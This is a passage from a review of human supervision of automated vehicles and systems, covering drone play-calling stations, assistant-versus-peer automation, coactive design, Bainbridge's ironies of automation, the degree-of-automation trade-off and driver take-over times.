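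Requiring consent might not have saved the aircraft. In another experiment in the same review, operators had to approve attack plans proposed by simulated combat drones. Because the proposals were usually right, the operators got into the habit of accepting them, and they hit more non-targets at higher levels of automation.

Checking everything also takes time. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise a series of experiments for the US Air Force. In one, people took longer to choose routes with a highly automated planner because they knew it made mistakes and checked its answers. In a later one, participants tended to miss an error made by a planner that had been right several times in a row. When people could choose the level of automation, personality seemed to affect their choice. The more extraverted participants preferred a veto, while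 the less extraverted preferred to give consent.

### Calling a play

With approval or veto, the supervisor reacts to what the computer proposes, whereas in play-calling the supervisor gives the first instruction. The idea comes from team sports, where a captain calls out the name of a rehearsed move and the players know what to do. Similarly, a drone supervisor names a task and a place, and the automation works out the details.

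Ruff and Calhoun describe an early Air Force version called FLEX-IT, in which an operator could move between flying by hand and calling plays by voice. Nineteen drone operators found the concept promising, but they were judging storyboards and a demonstration, so their opinions don't measure its performance. In an intermediate control mode, the operator could bend a line on the map, called the "noodle", to show where the drone should fly next. People could usually draw a path in less than a minute. The researchers compared this with the estimated time needed to fly such paths by hand and calculated that drawing them took about 90% less of the operator's attention.

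The Air Force Research Laboratory then led development of a larger control station called IMPACT. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) describes one person using it to manage a dozen simulated vehicles, including aircraft, ground robots and boats, defending a military base.

The operator sits in front of four screens. The top screen always shows a live map of where the vehicles are and what they are doing. The operator works on plans on a touchscreen below it, so a half-finished plan never covers the map. The left screen shows reference information, and the right screen shows video from the vehicles.

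Suppose a message reports a suspicious person near the flight line. The operator uses a mouse, touch or voice to request air surveillance there. The software recommends an aircraft based on its fuel, the conditions and how soon it could arrive, then finds the quickest route that avoids the no-fly zones. The map shows this route as a dashed line. The operator can accept the plan or change it, for example by choosing a different sensor because visibility is poor. The line becomes solid once the play begins.

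The option to add a constraint addresses the problem of the cloudy valley, because the operator can supply a fact that the planner doesn't have. But designers have to write the plays in advance, and some events won't match any of them. IMPACT therefore lets the operator build a new play or take manual control of a vehicle. *Interface Design for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicles*, a dissertation on the project, explains that IMPACT's designers set out to support skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour, the three categories that Cummings took from Rasmussen.

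Draper and colleagues report that the station supported effective management of all twelve vehicles. An earlier 20-minute trial, with six vehicles and thirteen plays, went less well. The six operators who completed it mostly used the mouse. The speech system got about 22% of words wrong, and nobody managed to complete a play by touch. Better speech recognition and touchscreens could fix those faults. It is harder to know how the approach would work outside a simulator, with real vehicles that break down and opponents who try to confuse them.

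### What 27 experts wanted

People who already operate drones have fairly definite ideas about what a supervisor would need. Cook and Smallman, two researchers at a Californian company, interviewed 27 military and commercial experts on uncrewed aircraft and boats for *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (2013). Nearly all had worked as a vehicle operator, sensor operator or mission commander.

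Thirteen of the experts marked on a chart how much of each task people did at the time, and how much people ought to do in about twenty years, when one person might manage several vehicles on several missions. They marked most current tasks as fully human, including everything the mission commander did. For the future, they gave automation much of the work of detecting and assessing problems, but wanted people more involved in deciding what to do, especially when the consequences were serious.

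The interviewers had told the experts that the aim was to design automation as "a peer or assistant" and not as a replacement, and that a human supervisor would always be critical. The experts were filling in the details of an arrangement the researchers had already chosen, so their answers are weak support for keeping a supervisor.

Their complaints about existing equipment are better evidence, because they came from daily experience. Pilots of the Reaper, a large armed drone, would get an alert when the aircraft was not close to its assigned altitude. Sometimes the aircraft was temporarily prioritizing speed and would correct itself. At other times, the pilot had left the speed lever short of fully forward to save fuel, and the altitude would stay wrong until someone acted. The alert was the same in both cases, so the pilot had to search other displays to find the cause. Some operators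 wrote starting values on their screens in dry-erase marker so they could see whether a reading had changed. One trainer estimated that 90% of training went into "developing and teaching work-arounds".

Cook and Smallman concluded that supervisors need to see trouble developing, with enough context to judge its cause and urgency, instead of waiting for an alarm. Eight instructors at an Air Force training centre helped work out what a display for this purpose should contain. They wanted to see a problem's type and severity immediately, but were happy to look up details such as exactly how long it might last. More vehicles will produce more alerts, and a supervisor who has to investigate each one from scratch will soon fall behind.

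### Military plans and practice

In a 2009 plan for uncrewed systems, the US Department of Defense expected the operator of one vehicle on one mission to become a manager of several vehicles and missions. Progress was slow at first, and people were still doing much of the work they were supposed to supervise. By 2013, according to Cook and Smallman, attempts to have one crew member control several Predators had had limited success. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2012 that the armed forces were making too little use of automation that already worked, including tools for detecting faults and planning missions.

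Seapower's *Analyst*, an undated report from a defence conference, describes a similar gap in the US Navy. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the conference that most uncrewed military vehicles either worked alone, usually on surveillance, or depended entirely on remote operators. He thought about 90% of the Pentagon's missions fell into the "messy middle", where a vehicle does some things by itself and people step in to varying degrees. The Triton, a naval surveillance drone, could fly its usual missions largely on its own, but to help aim missiles it would need people to operate its sensors and direct its flight.

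Clark also said that uncrewed ships meant to operate alone for months were running for about a week before they needed fuel and repairs, and that the Navy might have to keep people aboard some of them all the time. Those people would serve partly as mechanics, which isn't one of the five jobs Sheridan and Hennessy list.

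## The case for automation as an assistant or a peer

Some designers would remove the operator, and others would have the operator supervise the automation. A third group would keep the person doing the job and build software that assists with it, or that takes on part of it as a colleague would. Writers often treat assistants and peers as the same thing, as Cook and Smallman's interviewers did with their drone experts, but a peer can do things that many engineers would never let an assistant do.

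### Three tests

An assistant differs from a peer in who may start a task, who may refuse one, and who knows what the job is for. (Software "knows" a goal, in this sense, if it stores a description of the goal and can check plans against it.)

The van's parking alarm is an assistant. It can only sound a warning, it can't reject the driver's instructions, and it has no information about the van's destination. The courier's delivery software is a peer. It changed the plan without being asked, and it could do so sensibly because it stored the day's deliveries. If the courier told it to squeeze past the truck, it could reject the instruction and suggest the next street instead.

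Real systems often pass one test and fail another. Automatic emergency braking starts without being asked, but its only goal is to avoid a collision. A satellite navigation system stores the destination but can't stop a driver from going the wrong way. Waymo's robotaxi is closer to a peer than either, because it requests help, stores the destination, and may stay where it is after the remote helper has drawn a path. In that exchange the person is the assistant, as the term "remote assistance" implies.

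### Pilots and their associates

Much of the thinking about automation as an assistant comes from aviation. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a set of guidelines for NASA, Billings (1991) began with the rule that the pilot in command bears the final responsibility for a flight. The other principles follow from this rule. Pilots can command only if they are involved in the flight, which requires enough information about it. They must also be able to monitor the automation, so it has to behave predictably enough for them to tell a fault from normal operation.

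Billings also wanted automation to monitor the pilot, because pilots fail too, and wanted each to know what the other intends. Both principles go beyond the role of an ordinary assistant. A monitor can't detect a problem without knowing what the pilot is trying to do. The MD-11 airliner, which was then entering service, already inferred its pilots' intentions in some phases of flight and adjusted the aircraft and engines to match recommended procedures. That brings its automation fairly close to a peer on two of the tests. But Billings still described automation as a "tool or resource", and his list of desirable attributes included subordination.

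Aviation offers a good argument for simple assistants. Airliners began to carry ground proximity warning systems in 1975, and Billings reports a sharp decline since then in accidents where crews flew aircraft they still controlled into the ground. The system only alerts the pilots, who then have to climb. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other improvements as the cause, but the warning addresses exactly the kind of accident that declined.

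From 1986 to 1992, the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called the Pilot's Associate. According to *A UAV Pilot's Associate* (2009), the programme's software would analyse the aircraft's systems and surroundings and give the pilot tactical recommendations in real time. The paper argues that the technology had since become more relevant, because drone pilots make critical decisions thousands of miles from their aircraft. Such a system is an assistant, rather than the colleague its name suggests, because it leaves the decision to the pilot.

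Even good automation can add to the work of the person it assists. Billings cites observations that cockpit automation may reduce workload when it is already fairly low, as in cruise, and increase it during a busy climb or descent, when pilots have to reprogram the computer as well as fly. He wasn't sure whether this problem was inherent in automation or came from badly designed controls. Either way, designers can't work out a pilot's remaining workload just by subtracting the automated tasks.

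### Objections to dividing tasks by list

Critics of Fitts's list object that it treats automation as simply subtracting tasks from people's work. Engineers nicknamed the approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (Dekker and Woods, 2002) argues that no such list can show how people and automation should coordinate. Automation transforms the work that remains, so people have to change their skills and routines.

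If a designer gives the van's steering to software and leaves the courier in charge of everything else, the courier must learn which gaps in traffic the software will accept, tell it about closed roads, and recognise when it has misread a traffic cone. None of these tasks existed when the courier was driving. *Requirements for effective function allocation*, a review of the subject, calls them teamwork functions, as distinct from the "taskwork" that the designer divided. It adds that each person or machine must be able to perform all its functions together, including the teamwork. A courier who could manage each duty separately might still be unable to manage them all at once at a busy junction.

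Dekker and Woods would therefore ask "How do we make them get along together?" instead of who does what. A historical criticism in *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further. It argues that the field Fitts helped to found tried from the beginning to make people perform more reliably, like the machines it compared them with, mainly through training, design and automation, which would mean that the list was never a neutral comparison.

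The levels of automation have a similar problem. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out that a higher level doesn't always give the machine more power. Software that narrows the options to three ranks low on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. But if the person can't see what it discarded, it may influence the outcome more than software that picks one option from a visible list. "Autonomy" can also mean either being able to do a job without help or being free to decide what to do. A machine can do every step of a task by itself and still have no freedom to decide, because it acts only on a person's order.

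Johnson and his co-authors prefer the "Un-Fitts list", which describes how people and machines can make up for each other's limits. This aim is attractive, but the designer still has to decide who steers. The critics' case is strongest as a warning that dividing the tasks is only the start of the design.

Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, complain that people who want to replace human drivers compare real human failures with imagined machine perfection. They add that accident statistics don't count the accidents that people prevent. They cite a 2013 study in which airline pilots reported resolving a safety-critical situation on one flight in five. If even one in 10,000 of those situations had become an accident, there would have been a crash every day.

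In 2017 the best self-driving car company's test drivers had to prevent a crash about once every 50,000 miles, while human drivers had an injury accident about once every 1.5 million miles. From this rough comparison, Johnson and Vera concluded that self-driving cars were ten to a hundred times worse than people. Waymo's crash record has since overturned that conclusion for city streets. Part of their argument still holds, because even these cars depend on remote helpers, though better software has reduced the amount of teamwork needed.

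### What a team player has to do

If automation is to be a peer, someone has to specify what that requires. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, did this by looking at how people coordinate and asking what software would need in order to join in. Their ten requirements, in simpler words, are:

1. Commit to working together, and say so when dropping out.
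2. Keep track of what the others intend and how they are getting on.
3. Be predictable, and predict what the others will do.
4. Accept direction.
5. Make status and intentions obvious.
6. Notice and interpret the others' signals.
7. Negotiate goals when the situation changes.
8. Treat plans as provisional and work them out jointly.
9. Help direct the others' attention to what matters.
10. Keep down the time and effort that coordination costs.

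Several of these are ordinary good engineering. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already identified two as fundamental. Users need to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and be able to redirect it easily. An assistant ought to meet both conditions, but the others become much harder to meet.

The first requirement is what Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact, an often unspoken agreement to put shared goals ahead of one's own short-term goals and to repair misunderstandings. Anyone who leaves the agreement must signal it. A driver rushing someone to hospital, for example, might switch on the hazard lights to tell other drivers not to expect normal behaviour. Software would have to signal when it was "unable or unwilling" to take part. Reporting a broken sensor is easy enough, but to report that it is unwilling, the software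 must compare an instruction with the shared goal and find a conflict. This is the most demanding form of the refusal test.

People find it difficult to interpret each other's signals even with good equipment. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one staff officer had noticed it, so he called the officer to make sure. A robotaxi's software has a similar problem when it sends a request to a remote helper. It may receive confirmation that someone opened the request, but this doesn't show that the helper has noticed, for example, a child behind a truck.

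Failures to meet the ninth requirement, managing attention, have caused accidents. When ice builds up unevenly on an aircraft's wings, the autopilot can compensate without alerting the crew. They may learn of the problem only when the autopilot reaches its limit and returns control of an aircraft that is already hard to fly. Billings cites a China Airlines 747 accident near San Francisco in which the crew didn't realise that automation was operating at its limits. A human copilot would probably have mentioned much earlier that keeping the wings level was taking more and more effort.

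The usual remedy is an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold, but it tends to sound too late, or too early and therefore too often. To choose the right moment, the software would need to estimate how fast the situation is getting worse and how busy the crew is.

Some of the requirements also conflict. Software that adapts to its operator's working style may become less predictable, which may make the operator reluctant to adapt to it. Every signal takes time to send and read, so a peer that explained everything would fail the tenth requirement. The list of ten gives designers no method for trading one requirement against another for a particular vehicle.

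### Coactive design at the blocked street

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, offer a method for doing that. They built on a robot from Terry Fong's 2001 doctoral research, which could avoid obstacles but was unreliable at judging whether it could drive through them. When unsure, it sent a picture to a person's handheld computer with a yes-or-no question. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself. It worked much like a modern robotaxi with a remote helper, so the blocked street is a good example of the method.

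The designer first breaks the job into parts and lists what each part requires, including knowledge, skill, sensors and time. The designer then chooses who performs the job and who supports it, and rates both parties on each part using four colours. For the performer, green means able to do the part, yellow means not perfectly reliable, orange means some ability but not enough, and red means no ability. For the supporter, green means that help makes the work more efficient, yellow means that help makes it more reliable, orange means that help is essential, and red means that the supporter can't help.

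If the car is the performer and the remote helper is the supporter, the ratings might look like this. These are illustrative, and an engineer would base real ratings on tests.

| Part of the job | Car | Helper | What the helper adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the gap beside the truck | Green | Red | Nothing, since the car's sensors measure distance better |
| Judge whether the truck will leave soon | Yellow | Yellow | A second opinion from watching the crew unload |
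| Decide whether to use the private driveway | Orange | Orange | A judgement that the car's normal rules don't allow it to make |
| Plan a path round the truck | Green | Green | A quick sketch that may save time |
| Steer, and brake for pedestrians | Green | Red | Nothing useful, because the video arrives late |

A traditional allocation would consider only the car's column and give the helper whatever the car couldn't do, which here is just the driveway decision. The second column shows that the helper could also assist with the truck's departure and the path, which the car could manage alone but might handle better with help. Johnson and colleagues call these soft dependencies. In a hard dependency, such as the driveway, the job can't continue without help. They suspect that soft dependencies separate great teams from good ones. People attend to them all the time, for instance by mentioning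 that they are running late or that it has started to rain.

The designer then works out what must be observable, predictable and directable for each kind of help. For the driveway decision:

- **Observable:** The helper must see the driveway, the gap and anyone about to step into it. The car's software needs to receive word that somebody is dealing with the request.
- **Predictable:** The helper must be able to count on the car to ask before it enters the driveway, and must know what it will do if no answer arrives.
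- **Directable:** The helper's answer must change what the car does, and the helper needs a way to withdraw it if a resident's car appears.

Designers should take particular care over what the car does when the helper doesn't answer. Fong's robot went ahead on its own judgement, which may be fine on rocky ground. If a car did the same on a private driveway, management by consent would become management by exception whenever the helper was slow. The car should probably wait for an answer, even if this holds up traffic.

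Extra information can get in the way, because a helper with twelve camera views may miss the important one. Johnson and colleagues want designers to provide just enough information for the chosen kind of help. With Fong's robot, for example, the helper needed only one picture and two buttons.

The designer should also try reversing the roles. If the helper drives remotely and the car assists, the video delay makes the helper unreliable at steering, so the car's automatic braking becomes much more important. The helper would also need to know how long the delay was. Someone sitting in the car could instead share the steering with the car through forces on the wheel, which would need a third set of ratings.

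Each solution can create new dependencies, so the method ends by checking the effects of every change. A blind person who gets a guide dog no longer needs to see the way but must be able to control where the dog goes. Similarly, a robotaxi company that uses remote helpers needs enough of them on duty for events such as the San Francisco power cut. A table for one car and one helper would not show this need, because it leaves out the hundreds of other cars that might need the same helper.

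The method is also closer to Fitts's list than its inventors' criticisms of the list might suggest. It starts with a conventional breakdown of tasks, and then someone rates what people and machines can do. Its ratings improve on the list because they apply to one job with particular equipment and cover the ability to help with a task as well as the ability to do it.

### A test in a robot competition

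Johnson's team at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition used coactive design in DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which twenty-six teams from eight countries remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. The robot had to walk over mud and debris, connect a hose to a tap and turn a valve, and get into a vehicle and drive it along a road with obstacles. The organisers delayed communications by at least half a second and limited data, partly to encourage teams to make their robots autonomous. Johnson's team used more data, and accepted a penalty for it, so that the operator and robot could work together closely.

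The team won with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up and 34 for third place. Its robot fell 12 times, and only the runner-up's robot fell as few times. The operator controlled the robot's arms mostly by dragging a virtual arm on the screen, which turned red if the real arm couldn't reach the position. This method accounted for 99% of arm commands in the hose task. But in three of the five hose runs, the operator also had to set individual joints by hand, and the team would have failed those runs if it had removed the old joint controls as redundant.

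In an earlier attempt, the team recorded a successful sequence for grasping and lifting the hose and had the robot replay it automatically. The replay often failed because the robot couldn't verify its own grasp and the operator had no chance to check it. The team then had the script pause at each step and display the next one, but an operator who saw a mistake coming could only abort. The script became useful once the operator could change, repeat or skip a step.

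The victory is encouraging but doesn't prove that the method works. Its inventors were also its users, and a team with better programmers might have won anyway. The inventors acknowledge that a creative designer could have devised the same displays without it. Controlled experiments with automated teammates test more fairly whether such designs improve performance.

### Tools or teammates

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, is a prominent opponent of calling machines teammates. He would prefer designers to think of them as powerful tools under human control. He argues that the word misleads designers into imitating human colleagues when they could be exploiting what computers do differently, and that it blurs responsibility. Only a human teammate can share the blame for an accident, but a company might find it convenient to suggest that a program can too.

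Supporters of team play have conceded much of the first point. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no automation then existing or on the horizon could enter fully into a Basic Compact. They thought software might eventually be a team member in the way a young child or a novice can be, taking words literally and anticipating poorly. They also cited Billings and Woods, who argued that people and machines will always be unequal at coordinating, so such teams will always be difficult to design. Software now handles ordinary language much better, so the comparison with a child is partly out of date, but the point about blame doesn't depend on how capable the software is.

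One reply is that team design doesn't require machines to resemble people. Johnson and colleagues illustrate interdependence with a railway engine and a cargo wagon, neither of which resembles a person. The engine pulls, the wagon holds the cargo, and the coupling between them has to fit both. The requirements for the blocked street would also be the same whether the engineers called the car a tool or a teammate. This is a fair defence of the method, but it suggests that the method doesn't need the word "teammate".

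Calling automation a "tool" can mislead designers. People expect a good tool to be unobtrusive, and developers of automation have sometimes been advised to build systems that users barely notice. Klein and colleagues argue for the opposite, because pilots using highly automated flight management systems have often wondered what the computer was doing, why, and what it would do next. If a vehicle can change its plan while nobody is watching, the people working with it need to know the plan, and designers who think of it as a simple tool may forget to show them.

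The language of teamwork has spread well beyond robotics laboratories. The European Union Agency for Railways' *New form of teamwork* (2023) describes automation that carries out complex tasks as increasingly a team member and no longer only a tool, and draws lessons for railway signalling from air traffic control. But the people who write detailed specifications seem to mean something fairly modest by "team". *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers into six categories. One category is partly meant to ensure that humans keep ultimate authority, including the power to override the robot. In another, people set the robot's level of automation and define its responsibilities.

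The same collection includes requirements that few people would write for a tool, such as detecting that the operator is tired and adjusting the work to suit, although Shneiderman's supporters could fairly say that a teammate whom one person can always overrule is still a tool. Mavridou and colleagues also report finding no case studies that included ethical requirements, so the worry about responsibility has had little effect on this kind of specification.

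Those who see automation as an assistant and those who see it as a peer disagree most about whether it should be able to refuse a person's instructions. By 1991, some airliners had flight controls that stopped pilots from exceeding set limits, and a robotaxi can reject a path that a helper proposes. Both systems can refuse in practice, whether their designers call them assistants or peers. If the robotaxi wrongly stayed put and blocked an ambulance, investigators would still have to divide the blame between the helper and the company that wrote the software.

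## Whether people can monitor automation and take over in time

A supervisor or backup driver can prevent an accident only by noticing trouble and acting in time. Google's trials with commuters suggested that people do this badly, but the trials had no comparison group. By then, psychologists had studied the problem for decades, at first in factories and control rooms.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic statement of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers often see operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate. The operator ends up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", many of them difficult, and loses the routine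 work that used to provide practice.

Automation usually leaves people with two jobs, watching it and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge thought that taking over was harder than it looked. An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments. A novice overshoots and then overcorrects, so the output swings back and forth. Someone who has only watched for months may have become a novice again. If the readings then look strange, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was clumsy. People also mostly take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, and by then they have lost some of their skill through lack of practice.

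People who take over also need to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. A driver who is watching a film when the car sounds an alarm has a few seconds to get that feel for the situation.

A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors than anyone could, and faster, the person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Good automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, as an autopilot does when ice builds up on a wing. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

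Bainbridge's remedies depended on how much time there was to respond. If a process can stop safely and cheaply, it should stop automatically, which is roughly what a robotaxi does at the blocked street. If a failure develops within seconds, the automation has to handle it. If designers can't make it do so and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the system. Between these extremes, operators could control the process by hand for part of each shift or practise in a simulator, but a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Her last irony was that the most successful automation, which rarely requires human intervention, may require the most spending on training. Airlines can pay for that, but most people who buy a partly automated car get no training beyond the manual.

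The paper's argument relies on other people's research, and the evidence for its claims about attention, trust and skill varies in quality.

### Attention, trust and skill

Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. The evidence came from Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who had people watch a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour but still caught roughly three-quarters, so Bainbridge's description of this kind of monitoring as "humanly impossible" is too strong. But Mackworth's volunteers had something to report several times an hour, while a driver may wait months for a serious failure. Catching three-quarters would also not be good enough if each miss could kill someone.

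Employers have tried to make people who monitor automation pay attention by giving them a small task, such as requiring plant operators to write readings in a log. Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Trust causes a different problem, because it grows with experience and most experience of good automation is uneventful. Suppose a car's steering software makes a dangerous mistake once every 5,000 miles, and its owner drives 1,000 miles a month. The chance of a month without a mistake is about 82%, so most owners will see no mistakes in their first month and conclude that the car doesn't need watching. Their trust is reasonable given what they have seen, but it is too high, because a million such cars would make about 200,000 dangerous mistakes in that month.

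In a driving-simulator experiment by Radlmayr and colleagues, people braked later in an emergency if the automation had always worked than if it had worked only half the time. Designers can hardly fix this by adding failures, because people would then stop trusting the system. Some operators already trust automation too little. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual. She also cited a study in which a computer aid worsened operators' performance because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

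The evidence that unused skills decay is weaker than the idea's prominence suggests. In a 1958 experiment, Ammons and colleagues taught people to keep a model aeroplane level and pointing straight ahead despite disturbances. Those who returned after one or two years performed worse than they had at the end of practice, but recovered in about 15 minutes. Other laboratory work suggests that people retain continuous skills such as steering fairly well and forget step-by-step procedures sooner. A driver who has relied on automation might therefore still steer competently but forget how to switch a particular system off.

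Evidence from working pilots is mostly indirect. Haslbeck and Hoermann found in 2016 that short-haul pilots flew better by hand in a simulator than long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings. But the two groups flew different types of aircraft, and the long-haul pilots might have had less manual practice to begin with. A proper test would need one group to stop using automation for a long period while another continued, which few airlines or drivers would accept. American regulators have nevertheless urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions permit. This is a sensible precaution because 15 minutes of rustiness, though mostly harmless in a laboratory, could be fatal on an approach to land.

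### Experiments in which the automation fails

In 1995, Mica Endsley, who devised the freeze test of situation awareness, and a colleague ran an early experiment on being out of the loop. Participants used an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend a choice, to make navigation decisions for a car. Automation ranged from none to full, with three levels in between. The system then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

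People who had used the automation took longer to decide after it failed, and those with lower situation awareness were slower. They lost less awareness when they had kept more control over the decisions. They still perceived the basic facts but understood less of what those facts meant. The researchers concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively solving a problem to passively receiving an answer. This would explain why someone can look at the road throughout a journey and still not be ready to drive.

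Later researchers described a broader trade-off. A higher degree of automation (DOA) should improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works, but make performance worse when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

Three of them had tested this in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. One system counted as more automated than another if it did more of the same stage of a task, or if it also took over a later stage, such as choosing an action. Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects. The researchers therefore ranked the results within each experiment, treating statistically indistinguishable results as ties, and calculated a correlation called Kendall's tau. If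 there are no ties, the formula is:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A value of +1 means that the score rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every increase.

| Measure | Average τ with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
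| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 |

The benefit in routine work was the most consistent result. The harm to performance after a failure appeared in five of the nine experiments that measured it, and the findings on workload ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Tau also does not measure the size of an effect, so a slight but statistically reliable delay would count as much as a disastrous one.

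The trade-off was sharper in six experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, which only a few of the six measured. The practical advice is to leave some decisions to people who may have to take over. This favours asking for a supervisor's consent over offering a veto, unless the supervisor approves requests out of habit.

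### Nuclear crews and a dispute

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and most of the tasks were simpler than running a power station or flying a large drone. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same effect among licensed nuclear operators. The crews carried out test procedures on a plant's pressure-relief system in a full-scale control-room simulator. A computerised procedure system gave them varying amounts of help, including none.

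The results did not fit the pooled findings. Situation awareness improved with more automation, and the expected changes in workload and in performance after a failure did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues answered that the experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns people who lose the automation they depend on or get wrong advice from it. Their strongest point was that in the difficult scenarios a valve in the plant did not close, but the computerised procedures kept working. An aid that keeps working ought to help a crew deal with a broken valve.

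They also objected to the measure of situation awareness because it tested whether operators knew which readings were important. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure, and it may have had too few crews to detect a real difference. When asked, the operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. Wickens and colleagues thought this result deserved more weight.

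In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to each criticism and kept their conclusion. They also object to this line of research more broadly. In a reply to another critic, they argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, so it is not practical to predict performance in them from laboratory data. They would rather study complex workplaces and draw design principles from them.

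The reply by Wickens and colleagues is convincing about the broken valve, but the nuclear results still don't support the lumberjack effect. Even the effect's defenders accept that it may or may not apply to complex workplaces. For vehicles, the dispute matters most for professionals. A trained drone crew whose engine fails while the autopilot keeps working is in much the same position as the nuclear operators, and more automation may well help them, whereas a car owner whose steering software suddenly fails is in a position closer to that of the students.

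### How long drivers take to resume control

Drivers of Level 3 cars are allowed to stop watching the road, so they depend on a warning, called a take-over request, when the software reaches its limits. Take-over time is the time from the request, or from the event itself if there is no request, until the driver steers, brakes or presses a button to resume control.

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 520 average take-over times for different groups and conditions, drawn from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants in total. The mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 65 miles an hour travels about 260 feet. The averages ranged from 0.69 seconds to 19.79 seconds, with the highest coming from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

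The researchers compared conditions within the same experiment to see what lengthened or shortened the response.

| Comparison | Average change in take-over time |
|---|---|
| Long rather than short time available | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed rather than alert with no other task* | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Other traffic rather than none* | 0.49 seconds longer |
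| Looking at something else, hands free | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Take-over request rather than none | 0.58 seconds shorter |
| Second take-over rather than first | 1.00 second shorter |
| Sound or vibration rather than a visual signal alone* | 1.41 seconds shorter |

*Five or fewer experiments.

Zhang and colleagues also correlated conditions with response times across all the experiments and fitted a statistical model that included several factors at once. The model predicts the logarithm of the take-over time, so each factor multiplies the time instead of adding a fixed number of seconds. Urgency, a device in the hand and an audible warning had the largest effects. Age had no consistent effect.

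Some of these differences reflect how fast drivers chose to respond more than how fast they could. Drivers with plenty of time have no reason to hurry, so taking 20 seconds to respond to a 60-second countdown doesn't mean they needed that long. A more useful finding for designers is that one practice take-over shortened response times by about a second, nearly as much as putting down a phone, although the experiments can't show how long the benefit would last in ordinary driving.

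Average take-over times are a poor guide to safety because the drivers who are slowest to take over are the most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020) make this point about their own data in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, and add that they measured how quickly people took over, not how well. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, note that take-over times have a long tail of slow responses. In one experiment they list, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If those times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for response times, about one driver in 12 would have needed more than seven seconds and one in 80 more than ten. The situation was not urgent, so some of them could probably have taken over faster.

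Many experiments have given distracted drivers seven seconds to take over. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers who take over within that time still have poor situation awareness, and that seven seconds may be too short for most people in real conditions. Recommended times in the studies they compared ranged from five to 15 seconds. However, drivers may treat a warning that comes very early as a false alarm if they can't see any problem.

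Their solution is to adjust the time to the driver and the situation:

time available = predicted take-over time + buffer

Beyond the take-over time, drivers need a buffer to understand the scene and complete the manoeuvre. Using the times recommended in earlier experiments, Liang and colleagues calculated an average buffer of 6.00 seconds on top of an average take-over time of 2.65 seconds. A car at 65 miles an hour covers about 825 feet in those 8.65 seconds. Software can give that much warning before the end of a mapped road, but not before a stopped truck it hasn't recognised.

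Nearly all these results come from simulators; only five of Zhang and colleagues' 129 experiments used real cars. Liang and colleagues contrast the simulator results with 1,143 take-overs reported by four manufacturers, which took an average of just 1.14 seconds. But those drivers were testing automated cars on public roads, and their job was to watch for trouble. Their speed doesn't show that an ordinary owner watching a film would take over as quickly.

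### The death in Tempe

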